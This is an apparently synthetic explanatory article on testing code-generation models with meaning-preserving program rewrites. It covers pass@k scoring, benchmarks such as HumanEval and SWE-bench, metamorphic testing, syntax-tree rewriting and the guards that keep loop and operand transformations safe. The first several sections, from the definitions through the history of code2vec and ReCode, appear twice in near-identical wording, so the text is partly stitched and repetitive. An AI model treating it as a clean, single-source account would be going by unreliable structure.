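# Testing code-generation models with program rewrites that preserve meaning

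## What is being tested, and the terms needed to follow it

A code-generation model is a language model that writes programs, usually from a short description in English and sometimes from a partly written program. The standard way to test one is to give it a fixed set of programming problems and count how many of its programs work. This count does not show whether a correct answer depended on what the problem asks for or on the exact words, names and layout used to present it. To find out, researchers change the problem's text without changing the task, then run the model again.

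Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, give a case small enough to show almost whole. The task is to remove the lowercase letters from a string, so that "PYTHon" becomes "PYTH". In the original prompt the function has the name `remove_lowercase`. In the rewritten prompt it is `removeLowercase`, and nothing else differs. Under each name stands the body that CodeGen-16B-mono, a model with 16 billion parameters, wrote for it:

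```python
def remove_lowercase(str1):        # original
    return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])

def removeLowercase(str1):         # renamed
    str2 = str1.lower()
    return str2
```

The top function passes its tests. The bottom one turns "PYTHon" into "python", which is close to the opposite of the request.

The task can't simply have been too hard for the model, because the model solved it under the other name. The result changed with the spelling of the name, which has no bearing on what the function should do. One pair can't show why the spelling mattered. The training data may have contained the underscore version with a solution, or the underscore may just make the word "remove" easier to pick out. One pair also can't show how often this happens, and if a model's output is partly random, a single failure may be due to chance.

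The *original* is the benchmark item as published, and a *variant* is the same item after rewriting. The *surface form* of a task or program is its text, meaning its wording, names, layout and choice of constructs. A *semantics-preserving transformation* is a rewrite that keeps a program's behavior the same on every input. A *flip* is a task whose result changes between original and variant, in either direction.

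### Scoring a program by running it

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested generated programs as programmers usually do, by running them on inputs with known answers. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test. They argued against comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because any task has a huge number of correct programs that look nothing like the reference. When they tried BLEU, a text-overlap score, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

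Since the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next, Chen and colleagues draw *n* programs for each problem, count the *c* that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one out of *k* would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs that contain no correct program, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

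Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs, and 21 of those choices contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, is biased. In this example it gives 0.83.

The score depends heavily on *k*. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the same paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The usual figure is pass@1. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, one program per problem is enough, and pass@1 is the share of problems solved. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, still score most of their models this way, and compare prompts problem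 by problem to see which results changed.

Three benchmarks come up again and again:

- **HumanEval**, from the Codex paper, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A problem consists of a function's first line and a docstring, the description that sits inside the function. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, where the training data came from, already held solutions to many published ones.
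- **MBPP** (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short Python tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowd workers write them. Most have a one-sentence description, and each comes with three tests, which the prompt shows to the model. The `remove_lowercase` task is one of these.
- **SWE-bench** moves from single functions to whole projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. The model gets the report and the codebase and must produce a patch. At least one test that failed before the reference fix has to pass afterwards, and a median of 51 other tests check that nothing else broke.

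A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The successful `remove_lowercase` above keeps only uppercase characters, so it would turn "A1b" into "A" instead of "A1". The three examples in the prompt contain only letters, so they don't reveal the mistake. *HumanEval+* is meant to catch more of these mistakes and has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+ and found that almost all pass rates dropped with the added tests.

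### Programs as trees

A program is a string of characters, but a rewriting tool rarely works on the characters. It works on the syntax tree (in full, the abstract syntax tree or AST), which is what a parser produces when it reads the program: a set of nested nodes for loops, assignments, names and so on. Take three lines that add up a list of numbers:

```python
total = 0
for n in nums:
    total = total + n
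```

Its tree looks roughly like this:

```text
Program
├─ Assign
│  ├─ target: Name "total"
│  └─ value:  Number 0
└─ For
   ├─ loop variable: Name "n"
   ├─ goes over:     Name "nums"
   └─ body
      └─ Assign
         ├─ target: Name "total"
         └─ value:  Add
            ├─ left:  Name "total"
            └─ right: Name "n"
```

Blank lines and comments don't appear in the tree, so changing them changes only the text. Other rewrites also change the tree. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* that renaming a variable alters only the labels at the tips of the tree, swapping two independent statements moves whole branches, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop removes nodes and inserts new ones.

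Two programs are semantically equivalent if, on every input, they produce the same results, the same errors and the same effects on files or the screen. A rewrite can easily break this equivalence. In the program above, `total + n` can become `n + total` because the order of addition doesn't matter for numbers. But if `total` started as an empty string and the loop joined pieces of text, the swap would put the pieces in reverse order. So a transformation needs a *guard*, a condition that must hold at a place in the code before the rewrite is safe there. When renaming a function, the guard is that everything that calls the function, including tests, must switch to the new name. No finite set of tests can establish equivalence on every input, and in practice people rely on strict guards, on running tests, or on some of both.

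### Checking a relation when the answer is unknown

The idea behind these experiments comes from ordinary software testing and predates language models. To test a program, one normally needs an *oracle*, a way to tell what the right output is, but often there isn't one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Nobody can check by eye that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns different distances for the two directions, it has a bug.

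This method is called metamorphic testing. It checks whether a program's outputs have the expected relation to each other, rather than whether each output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the sine function. Few people know offhand what sin(0.5) is, but sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so a program that gives different answers for 0.5 and π − 0.5 is wrong for at least one of them. Passing the check doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a program that returned zero for every input would also pass.

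Under the relation stated by Rabin and colleagues, a model that takes in code should give the same output for two semantically equivalent programs. If the model labels snippets, for example as buggy or not buggy, checking the relation only requires comparing the two labels.

Two correct programs can look quite different, so comparing a code-generation model's outputs directly would be a mistake. Instead, the same tests can be run on the program written for the original and the one written for the variant, once the calls use the right function name. Wang and colleagues contrast this with language models in general, where judging generated text is subjective and robustness is therefore hard to measure. For code generation, the tests serve as an oracle, though an imperfect one. They also fix the one-way weakness of the sine check. A model that fails on both original and variant satisfies the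 relation, but the tests reveal the failure, and when a result flips they show in which direction.

### Where a rewrite can enter

There are three places to make a change, and they raise rather different problems.

The problem statement is one part of the prompt that can be rewritten. A researcher can reword it, swap in synonyms or add typing errors. A parser can't check whether two English descriptions specify the same program, so someone has to judge whether the new wording still means the same thing. The function name is formally part of the code, but when the body is still empty, a name like `remove_lowercase` also describes the task.

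A rewrite can also change code in the prompt, such as the first half of a solution that the model has to complete, or a program that it has to repair or translate into another language. Such code has a syntax tree, so a tool can rewrite it mechanically and then run it to check whether it still behaves as before.

A rewrite can also cover the whole repository around a task. In SWE-bench, the average codebase has about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the *gold patch*, the reference edit that resolves the issue, adds or removes about 33 lines. Nearly all the code changed by a repository-wide rewrite is therefore code the model doesn't need to edit, though it may have to search through it to find the right place. Names are also harder to keep consistent across a repository. A renamed class must be updated in every file that imports it, and the bug report may still use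 the old name.

### From small classifiers to coding agents

The first targets were small models that attached labels to code. One of them, code2vec, predicted a Java method's name from its body. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a sorting method that code2vec labelled `sort` with 98.54% confidence, renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, and got the label `contains` with 99.97%. Adding an unused variable named `upperhexdigits` produced `escape`. They used the model's internals to compute which new name would push the output towards a label of their choosing, and in the best case this worked 89% of the time. Rabin and colleagues tested code2vec without an attacker, by applying six fixed rewrites to Java methods. Renaming a single variable changed the prediction about 45% of the time. That figure overstates the problem because it includes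 predictions that were already wrong. Across rewrites and datasets, code2vec changed between 38% and 76% of its wrong predictions but only 10% to 43% of its correct ones. Variable names are also fair evidence of what a method does, so some sensitivity to them is arguably reasonable for this task.

In December 2022 ReCode applied the approach to models that write code, using test suites to check their output. Extending it to repositories took longer, I suspect simply because pass rates were too low for a fall to be measurable. In the first SWE-bench results, in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. By 2026 *coding agents*, models that work on a repository through tools over many steps, resolved enough issues for researchers to start rewriting the repositories used in the tests.

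## What is being tested, and the terms needed to follow it

A code-generation model is a language model that writes programs, usually from a short English description and sometimes from a half-finished program. The standard way to test one is to give it a fixed set of programming problems and count how many of its programs work. This count doesn't show whether a correct answer depended on the task itself or on the exact words, names and layout of the problem. To find out, researchers rewrite the problem without changing the task, then run the model again.

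Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, give a case small enough to show almost whole. The task is to remove the lowercase letters from a string, so that "PYTHon" becomes "PYTH". In the original prompt the function has the name `remove_lowercase`. In the rewritten prompt it is `removeLowercase`, there and in the examples of its use, and nothing else differs. Under each name stands the body that CodeGen-16B-mono, a model with 16 billion parameters, wrote for it:

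```python
def remove_lowercase(str1):        # original
    return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])

def removeLowercase(str1):         # renamed
    str2 = str1.lower()
    return str2
```

The top function passes its tests. The bottom one turns "PYTHon" into "python", which is close to the opposite of the request.

The task can't simply have been too hard for the model, because the model solved it under the other name. The spelling of the name doesn't affect what the function should do, yet the result changed with it. One pair doesn't show why the spelling mattered or how often this happens. Perhaps the training data held the underscore version with a solution attached, or perhaps the underscore makes the word "remove" easier to pick out. And if a model's output is partly random, a single failure may be due to chance.

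The *original* is the benchmark item as published, and a *variant* is the same item after rewriting. The *surface form* of a task or program is its text: the wording, names, layout and choice of constructs. A *semantics-preserving transformation* is a rewrite that keeps a program's behavior the same on every input. A *flip* is a task whose result changes between original and variant, in either direction.

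### Scoring a program by running it

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested generated programs as programmers normally do, by running them on inputs with known answers. A program counts as correct if it passes every test. They argued against scoring a program by comparing its text with a reference solution, because any task has a huge number of correct programs that look nothing like the reference. When they tried BLEU, a text-overlap score, they found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

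Since the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next, Chen and colleagues draw *n* programs for each problem, count the *c* that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one out of *k* would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of *k* programs that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. The benchmark score is the average of this share over all problems.

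Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs, and 21 of those choices contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Calculating pass@5 from the pass@1 estimate, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased.

The choice of *k* greatly affects the score. Codex, the OpenAI model that the same paper introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The usual figure is pass@1. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, one program per problem is enough, and pass@1 is the share of problems solved. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, still score most of their models this way, and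 compare prompts problem by problem to see which results changed.

Three benchmarks come up often. HumanEval, from the Codex paper, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A problem consists of a function's first line and its docstring, the description inside the function. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already held solutions to many published ones. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), has 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers. Most have a one-sentence description, and each has three tests, which the prompt includes. The `remove_lowercase` task comes from MBPP.

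*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. It contains 2,294 real issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. Given an issue and the codebase, the model must produce a patch. Each issue has at least one test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it, and a median of 51 other tests check that nothing else broke.

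A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The successful `remove_lowercase` above keeps only uppercase characters, so it would turn "A1b" into "A" when it should leave "A1". The three examples in the prompt contain only letters, so they don't reveal the mistake. HumanEval+ tries to catch such mistakes by adding 80 times as many tests to HumanEval. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, found that almost all pass rates dropped.

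### Programs as trees

A program is a string of characters, but a rewriting tool rarely works on the characters. It works on the syntax tree (in full, the abstract syntax tree or AST), which is what a parser produces from the program: a set of nested nodes for loops, assignments, names and so on. Take three lines that add up a list of numbers:

```python
total = 0
for n in nums:
    total = total + n
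```

The tree looks roughly like this:

```text
Program
├─ Assign
│  ├─ target: Name "total"
│  └─ value:  Number 0
└─ For
   ├─ loop variable: Name "n"
   ├─ goes over:     Name "nums"
   └─ body
      └─ Assign
         ├─ target: Name "total"
         └─ value:  Add
            ├─ left:  Name "total"
            └─ right: Name "n"
```

Blank lines and comments are not part of the tree, so changing them changes only the text. Other rewrites change the tree too. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* that renaming a variable changes only the labels on the tree's leaves, swapping two independent statements moves whole branches, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop removes nodes and inserts new ones.

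Two programs are semantically equivalent if, on every input, they produce the same results, errors and effects on files or the screen. In the program above, `total + n` can be rewritten as `n + total` because the order of addition doesn't matter for numbers. But if `total` started as an empty string and the loop joined pieces of text, the swap would put the pieces in reverse order. So a transformation needs a *guard*, a condition that must hold at a place in the code for the rewrite to be safe there. The guard for renaming a function is that everything that calls it, including the tests, must switch to the new name. No finite set of tests can establish that two programs behave the same on every input, and in practice people rely on strict guards, on running tests, or on some of both.

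### Checking a relation when the answer is unknown

The idea behind these experiments comes from ordinary software testing and is older than language models. Testing a program normally requires an *oracle*, a way to tell what the right output is, but often there isn't one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, use the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Nobody can check by eye that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances for the two directions, it has a bug.

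Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a program's outputs instead of checking the outputs themselves. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the sine function. Few people know the value of sin(0.5), but sin(π − x) always equals sin(x), so a program that gives clearly different answers for 0.5 and π − 0.5 is wrong for at least one of them. Passing the check doesn't prove that a program is correct, because one that returned zero for every input would also pass.

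Rabin and colleagues state the relation for a model that takes in code: its output should not differ between two semantically equivalent programs. If the model labels snippets, say as buggy or not buggy, comparing the two labels is enough to check this.

When a model's job is to write code, its outputs can be compared by running them, which is better than comparing them as text because two correct programs can look quite different. The same tests can check the model's program for the original and its program for the variant, once the calls use the right function name. The tests therefore serve as an oracle, though an imperfect one. Wang and colleagues contrast this with generated text in general, where judging quality is subjective and robustness is therefore hard to measure. Tests also avoid the weakness of the sine check, which a wrong program can pass. A model that fails on both the original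 and the variant satisfies the relation, but the tests show that it failed. When the results differ, the tests show which of the two programs failed.

### Where a rewrite can enter

There are three places to make a change, and they raise rather different problems.

A researcher can change the problem statement by rewording it, swapping in synonyms or adding typing errors. No parser can verify that two English sentences ask for the same program, so somebody has to judge whether the new wording keeps the original meaning. The function name is formally part of the code, but when the body is still empty, a name like `remove_lowercase` also describes the task.

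A rewrite can also change code in the prompt, such as the first half of a solution that the model has to complete, or a program that it has to repair or translate into another language. A tool can use the code's syntax tree to rewrite it mechanically, and if the program is complete, one can run it to check whether it still behaves as before.

The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, while the *gold patch*, the reference edit that resolves the issue, adds or removes about 33 lines. Nearly all the code that a repository-wide rewrite touches is therefore code the model doesn't need to edit, though it may have to search through that code to find the right place. Names are also harder to keep consistent across a repository. Renaming a class means updating every file that imports it, and the issue may still use the old name.

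### From small classifiers to coding agents

The early targets were small models that attached labels to code. One of them, code2vec, took the body of a Java method and predicted the method's name. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, started from a sorting method that code2vec labelled `sort` with 98.54% confidence, renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, and got the label `contains` with 99.97%. Adding an unused variable named `upperhexdigits` produced `escape`. They chose these names by using the model's internals to compute which ones would push the output towards a label they wanted, and in the best case this worked 89% of the time. Rabin and colleagues tested code2vec without an attacker, applying six fixed rewrites to Java methods. Renaming a single variable changed the prediction about 45% of the time. That figure overstates the problem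 because it includes predictions that were already wrong. Across the different rewrites and datasets, between 38% and 76% of code2vec's wrong predictions changed, compared with 10% to 43% of its correct ones. Variable names are also evidence about what a method does, so some sensitivity to them is arguably reasonable for this task.

In December 2022, ReCode applied the approach to models that write code, using test suites to check their output. Researchers took longer to apply it to repositories, probably because the pass rate was too low for them to measure a drop. In the first SWE-bench results, in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. By 2026, *coding agents*, models that work on a repository through tools over many steps, resolved enough issues for researchers to start rewriting the repositories used to test them.

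Partway through this shift, Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2019 to September 2024 and counted 121 distinct transformations. Of these papers, 86.5% used some form of renaming, 64.5% inserted code that never runs, and 58% changed loops and branches. Only 6% swapped one library call for an equivalent one, a change that programmers make all the time but a tool can easily get wrong. The most common tasks were spotting duplicate code and guessing method names, at 29% each, while code completion came to 9% and code repair to 4.5%. Java featured in 33 of the papers and Python in 19.

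The review listed code generation among the tasks that researchers should take up next, and HumanEval and MBPP among the benchmarks that none of its 45 papers had used. This gap is partly due to how the review searched for papers. ReCode had used both benchmarks in 2022, but the review doesn't cite it, perhaps only because the search looked for phrases such as "code models" and ReCode's title and abstract have "code generation models". Even so, most of what the 45 papers had measured about renaming by late 2024 concerned models that label or summarise existing code, very often Java. The same numbers may not hold for a model writing Python from a description.

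## Rewriting code through its syntax tree

Search-and-replace in a text editor is an unreliable way to rewrite a program. For example, renaming `n` to `k` in the line `for n in nums:` by replacing every `n` gives `for k ik kums:`. Searching for whole words fixes that, but it still changes an `n` that stands alone in a comment or an error message. Other errors are harder to notice because the code still runs. To negate the condition in `if a or b:`, an editor could put `not` in front of it, but Python reads `not a or b` as "(not a) or b". In a syntax tree the whole condition is one node, so a tool can put the negation above that node and print `not (a or b)`.

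A rewriting tool usually goes through five steps:

1. Parse the source text into a syntax tree.
2. Walk through the tree and collect the nodes that fit a pattern, such as "an `if` that has an `else`".
3. Check the guard at each of these nodes, and drop the node if the guard fails or the tool can't tell.
4. Replace the node, with everything under it, by a new subtree built from the old parts.
5. Print the tree as text again.

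*NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) lists every syntax-tree node where at least one of its rewrite rules applies, picks a rule at random, and fits the new node into the surrounding code. To preserve the code's meaning, it uses the tree and an approximate data-flow analysis, which traces where each variable gets its value.

Existing libraries handle most of the parsing and printing. According to the Python documentation's *ast* page, Python's built-in `ast` module can parse code into a tree of objects and compile such a tree into something Python can run. A file printed from this tree loses its comments and original layout, so the variant differs from the original in more ways than the researcher intended. LibCST keeps all the whitespace in its tree and can reprint a file exactly. Tree-sitter aims to parse any programming language and to give useful results even when the code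 has syntax errors, which helps when a prompt stops halfway through a function.

Some guards depend on what kind of value a variable holds, which a plain syntax tree doesn't record. The library astroid can sometimes infer it. Its documentation shows a function that returns `first + second` and a call to it with two variables set to 2 and 3. astroid infers from the code alone that the call returns 5.

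### Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop

The parser turns `for i in range(len(s)):` into a node with three parts: the loop variable `i`, the expression `range(len(s))`, and the body. A simple rule would look for loops over `range(...)` and make this replacement:

```python
# before
for i in range(len(s)):
    BODY

# after
i = 0
while i < len(s):
    BODY
    i = i + 1
```

If the body is `print(s[i])`, both versions print the same characters. With other bodies, the rule can break the program in at least three ways.

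The body may contain `continue`, as in `if s[i] == " ": continue`, which skips spaces. In the `for` loop, `continue` moves on to the next value of `i`. In the `while` loop, it jumps back to the test without reaching `i = i + 1`, so `i` stays at the space and the loop never ends. Chakraborty and colleagues prevent this by copying the update to just before each `continue`. They also copy it to just before each `break`, which is a mistake if later code reads `i`. A `for` loop that breaks at position 2 leaves `i` at 2, but the rewritten loop leaves it at 3.

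Even without `break`, the two loops leave `i` with different values. After a full pass over a five-character string, `i` is 4 after the `for` loop and 5 after the `while` loop. If the next line uses `s[i]` to get the last character, it works after the `for` loop and crashes after the `while` loop. With an empty string, the `for` loop never sets `i`, and the `while` loop sets it to 0.

The two loops can also run a different number of times if the body shortens `s`. Python evaluates the expression after `in` once, as the Python documentation's *Compound statements* page specifies, so the `for` loop's positions are fixed before the first pass. The `while` loop computes `len(s)` again before every pass. In Java and C, a `for` loop also tests its condition before every pass, so this problem doesn't arise, and a rule that is safe there may not be safe in Python.

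Wang and colleagues happen to illustrate the loop rewrite in ReCode with a body that does shorten `s`. The MBPP task `remove_Occ` asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The prompt includes the first half of a solution, which in its rewritten form is:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(s):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[0:i] + s[i + 1:]
        break
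    i = i + 1
```

The fourth line cuts one character out of `s`. This is safe only because `break` comes right after it, so neither loop goes on with the shortened string. With "hello" and "l", both loops stop at position 2 and leave "helo". Without the `break`, they part ways:

| `i` | `for` loop | `while` loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "h", no match | "h", no match |
| 1 | "e", no match | "e", no match |
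| 2 | "l", so `s` becomes "helo" | "l", so `s` becomes "helo" |
| 3 | "o", no match | "o", no match |
| 4 | reads `s[4]`, which no longer exists, and crashes | 4 < 4 is false, so the loop ends with "helo" |

The rewrite has removed a crash, so the two programs are not equivalent, even if the change looks like an improvement. A test that checks for the crash would now fail.

Rewrites are also harder to check when the code is half-written. If the character isn't in "hello", the `for` loop ends with `i` at 4 and the `while` loop ends with `i` at 5. Normally a tool could check whether later code reads `i`, but here the model hasn't written that code yet. This probably does little harm, since the model can see which loop it is continuing.

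One solution is a strict guard: use the simple `while` form only if the body has no `continue`, doesn't assign to `i` or change the length of `s`, and nothing afterwards reads `i`. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, instead chose a replacement that needs much less guarding:

```python
it = iter(range(len(s)))
while True:
    try:
        i = next(it)
    except StopIteration:
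        break
    BODY
```

Here `iter` takes the range once, at the start, and `next` fetches one number at a time. A `continue` goes back to `next(it)`, so the loop still advances. After the last pass, `i` keeps its last value, and if the string is empty, `i` stays unset. The version of `remove_Occ` without `break` would crash at the same point as the original.

The tool skips asynchronous loops, and it skips any loop if the program redefines `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`. It adds random characters to the variable name `it` to avoid a clash with an existing variable. Python loops can also have an `else` clause, which runs only if the loop ended without a `break`. The tool tracks this with an extra variable that changes just before each `break`.

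Hardly anyone would write a loop this way, though, and Wang and colleagues wanted rewrites that look like ordinary code. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, deliberately ignore naturalness, arguing that it has no accepted measure. Their example uses the simple `while` form, which is safe there because the code stores the length in a variable before the loop starts, the body has no `continue`, and nothing reads `i` afterwards. The tool also has to add `i += 1` to the body, although they describe the change as affecting only the loop header.

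### A catalogue of rewrites and their guards

NatGen, by Chakraborty and colleagues, used its transformations for training rather than testing. It made code from GitHub look unnatural, then trained a model to restore what the programmer had written. The six kinds of transformation were switching loop types, inserting dead code, swapping the branches of an `if`, swapping the two sides of a comparison, adding constructs known to confuse readers (such as squeezing `i = j; j += 1` into `i = j++`), and renaming variables. ReCode reused the loop switch, the dead code and the swapped comparison. SemRep (2026), a method for training models to edit code, follows ReCode's choice of perturbations in its robustness test, so it still relies on NatGen for its syntax rewrites.

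*Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) later added constant folding and copy propagation, which compilers use to make programs faster. The table shows these along with the most common structural rewrites. To save space, it puts nested blocks on one line, which isn't valid Python.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Main guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap branches | `if a: f() else: g()` | `if not (a): g() else: f()` | There is an `else`, and it isn't an `elif` |
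| Split an `and` | `if a and b: f()` | `if a: if b: f()` | Any `else` must go on both levels |
| Swap a comparison | `a < b` | `b > a` | Two operands only, not `a < b < c` |
| Reorder operands | `a + b` | `b + a` | Both are known to be numbers |
| Double negation | `if a:` | `if not not (a):` | Only the truth of `a` matters here |
| Always-true condition | `if i == 3:` | `if i == 3 and (8 > 6 or 8 < 6):` | The added part is true every time and has no side effects |
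| Dead code | `f()` | `if False: t = 0`, then `f()` | The block compiles, and `t` is a new name |
| Redundant try/except | `f()` | `try: f() except Exception: raise` | `Exception` has its usual meaning |
| Constant unfolding | `x = 5` | `x = 7 - 2` | Parentheses inside a larger expression |
| Constant folding | `m = 2*t - 1` | `m = 1` | `t` is 1 whenever this line runs |
| Copy propagation | `t = n - 1; n = t` | `n = n - 1` | Nothing later reads this value of `t` |

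Several of these guards prevent errors caused by missing parentheses. For example, replacing the 5 in `2 * 5` with `7 - 2` gives `2 * 7 - 2`, which is 12 instead of 10. Guan and colleagues avoid this by unfolding constants only in plain assignments such as `x = 5`, where the new expression doesn't need parentheses.

When the tool splits an `and` condition into two nested `if` statements, it must give each one a copy of any `else` block. For example, `if a and b: f() else: g()` calls `g` when either condition is false. If only the inner `if` had the `else: g()`, nothing would happen when `a` is false.

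Double negation preserves meaning in a condition but not everywhere. If `a` is 5, then `not not a` is `True`. An `if` takes the same branch for both, but `x = a` and `x = not not a` store different values.

Reordering operands is the riskiest of the short rewrites, because `+` also joins text and lists, where order matters, and programmers can define addition differently for their own classes. Mahmud and colleagues therefore use astroid to determine the types of both operands, and swap them only if it can determine both and both are on a list of safe types. In a function like `def add(a, b): return a + b`, the types of `a` and `b` can't be determined from the code, so a cautious tool has to leave many additions unchanged even though swapping their operands would be harmless.

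The rewrites never swap the two sides of `and` or `or`. The condition `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1` is safe when `x` is 0 because Python checks the left side first and stops if it is false. With the sides swapped, it would divide by zero.

Checking types isn't quite enough, either. Suppose `read()` returns the next number from a file that contains 1 and 2. Then `read() + 2 * read()` is 1 + 4 = 5, but swapping the two sides gives `2 * read() + read()`, which is 2 + 2 = 4. Both sides are numbers, and addition of numbers commutes, but the swap changes the order of the calls. The conditions that Mahmud and colleagues give for this rewrite cover types but not the order of calls. A full guard would also require that running one side can't affect the other.

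#### Code that never runs

Inserting dead code can break a Python function even though the code never runs. Python treats a variable as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere, even in places the program never reaches. If a function reads a global variable called `total`, inserting `if False: total = 0` makes `total` local, and the function fails because `total` has no value when it is read. So the inserted code should assign only to new names. It also has to compile. In ReCode's illustration, `if False: break` stands in front of a loop, and current versions of Python reject a `break` outside a loop even if it can never run.

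Whole repositories make this harder, because some programs inspect themselves. A function can list its own local variables, so adding one would change the result. Mahmud and colleagues therefore don't insert unused string variables into such functions. Another of their rewrites adds a method that does nothing to an existing class. It skips classes based on `Enum`, `NamedTuple` or similar types, where the framework restricts what a class may contain. They say that writing these conditions is the difficult part of the work. Repositories also lack the advantage of a short function, where everything relevant is in view. A single variant of a repository changes thousands of places, so a rule with a rare flaw will eventually reach a case where it fails.

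Their `try`/`except` rewrite adds a handler that catches an error and immediately raises it again, so the same error still reaches the rest of the program. They write `except Exception` rather than a bare `except`, which would also catch the signal sent when a user presses Ctrl-C.

Inserted code can preserve a program's meaning and still make a weak test. Chakraborty and colleagues put their dead code behind conditions such as `i < i`, which is never true. After training, their model restored the exact original 99% of the time when dead code had been inserted, compared with about 40% when variables had been renamed. They suspect that the dead code was too formulaic. A model that has seen enough of it in training could learn to skip it without following the rest of the program any better.

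#### Rewrites that copy a loop's body

Mahmud and colleagues also unroll `while` loops, which means writing out one pass of the loop separately:

```python
# before
while c:
    BODY

# after
while c:
    BODY
    while c:
        BODY
    break
```

The outer loop handles the first pass and the inner loop handles the rest. The final `break` stops the outer loop from starting over. The tool uses a loop for the outer layer instead of `if c:` because a `continue` or `break` in the first copy of the body needs a loop around it. The rewritten program tests `c` exactly as often as the original, which matters if the test has a side effect, such as reading a line from a file. The tool skips loops with an `else` clause because the added `break` would prevent that clause from running.

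#### Folding constants and removing copies

For constant folding, the tool needs to know what value a variable has at a particular line, and a loop may reach that line many times. Laneve and colleagues show how to do this with a needlessly roundabout program for the factorial of `n`:

```python
n = int(input())
tmp = 1
m = 2*tmp - 1
while n > tmp:
    tmp = tmp + 1
    m = m * n
    n = n - tmp + 1
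    tmp = tmp - 1
print(m)
```

The variable `tmp` changes twice in every pass, so a tool that looked only for variables that never change could not simplify it. Laneve and colleagues' method records the known values at each line, then updates these records until they stop changing. The records show that `tmp` is always 1 when Python tests the loop condition and always 2 when it updates `n`. The tool can then turn `2*tmp - 1` into 1, `n > tmp` into `n > 1`, and `n - tmp + 1` into `n - 1`. After that no line needs `tmp`, and removing it leaves the usual factorial program.

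Copy propagation works similarly, except that the tool records which variables currently hold the same value. In another version of the factorial, the loop computes `tmp = n - 1` and then sets `n = tmp`. Because nothing else depends on `tmp`, the tool can reduce this to `n = n - 1`.

Both methods simplify code. For their experiment, Laneve and colleagues did the reverse. They started with clean programs and added constants and copies that the two methods could remove.

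### Changing the order of definitions

All the rewrites so far change the code inside a function or class. A tool can also reorder the functions and classes within a file without changing their contents. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called SchrodingerRepo to test whether coding agents depend on the familiar layout of well-known projects.

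Python runs a file from top to bottom, so a definition can't use a name that doesn't exist yet. Take a file with four definitions in this order:

```python
def load(path): ...
class Base: ...
class Report(Base): ...
def save(report, options=load("defaults")): ...
```

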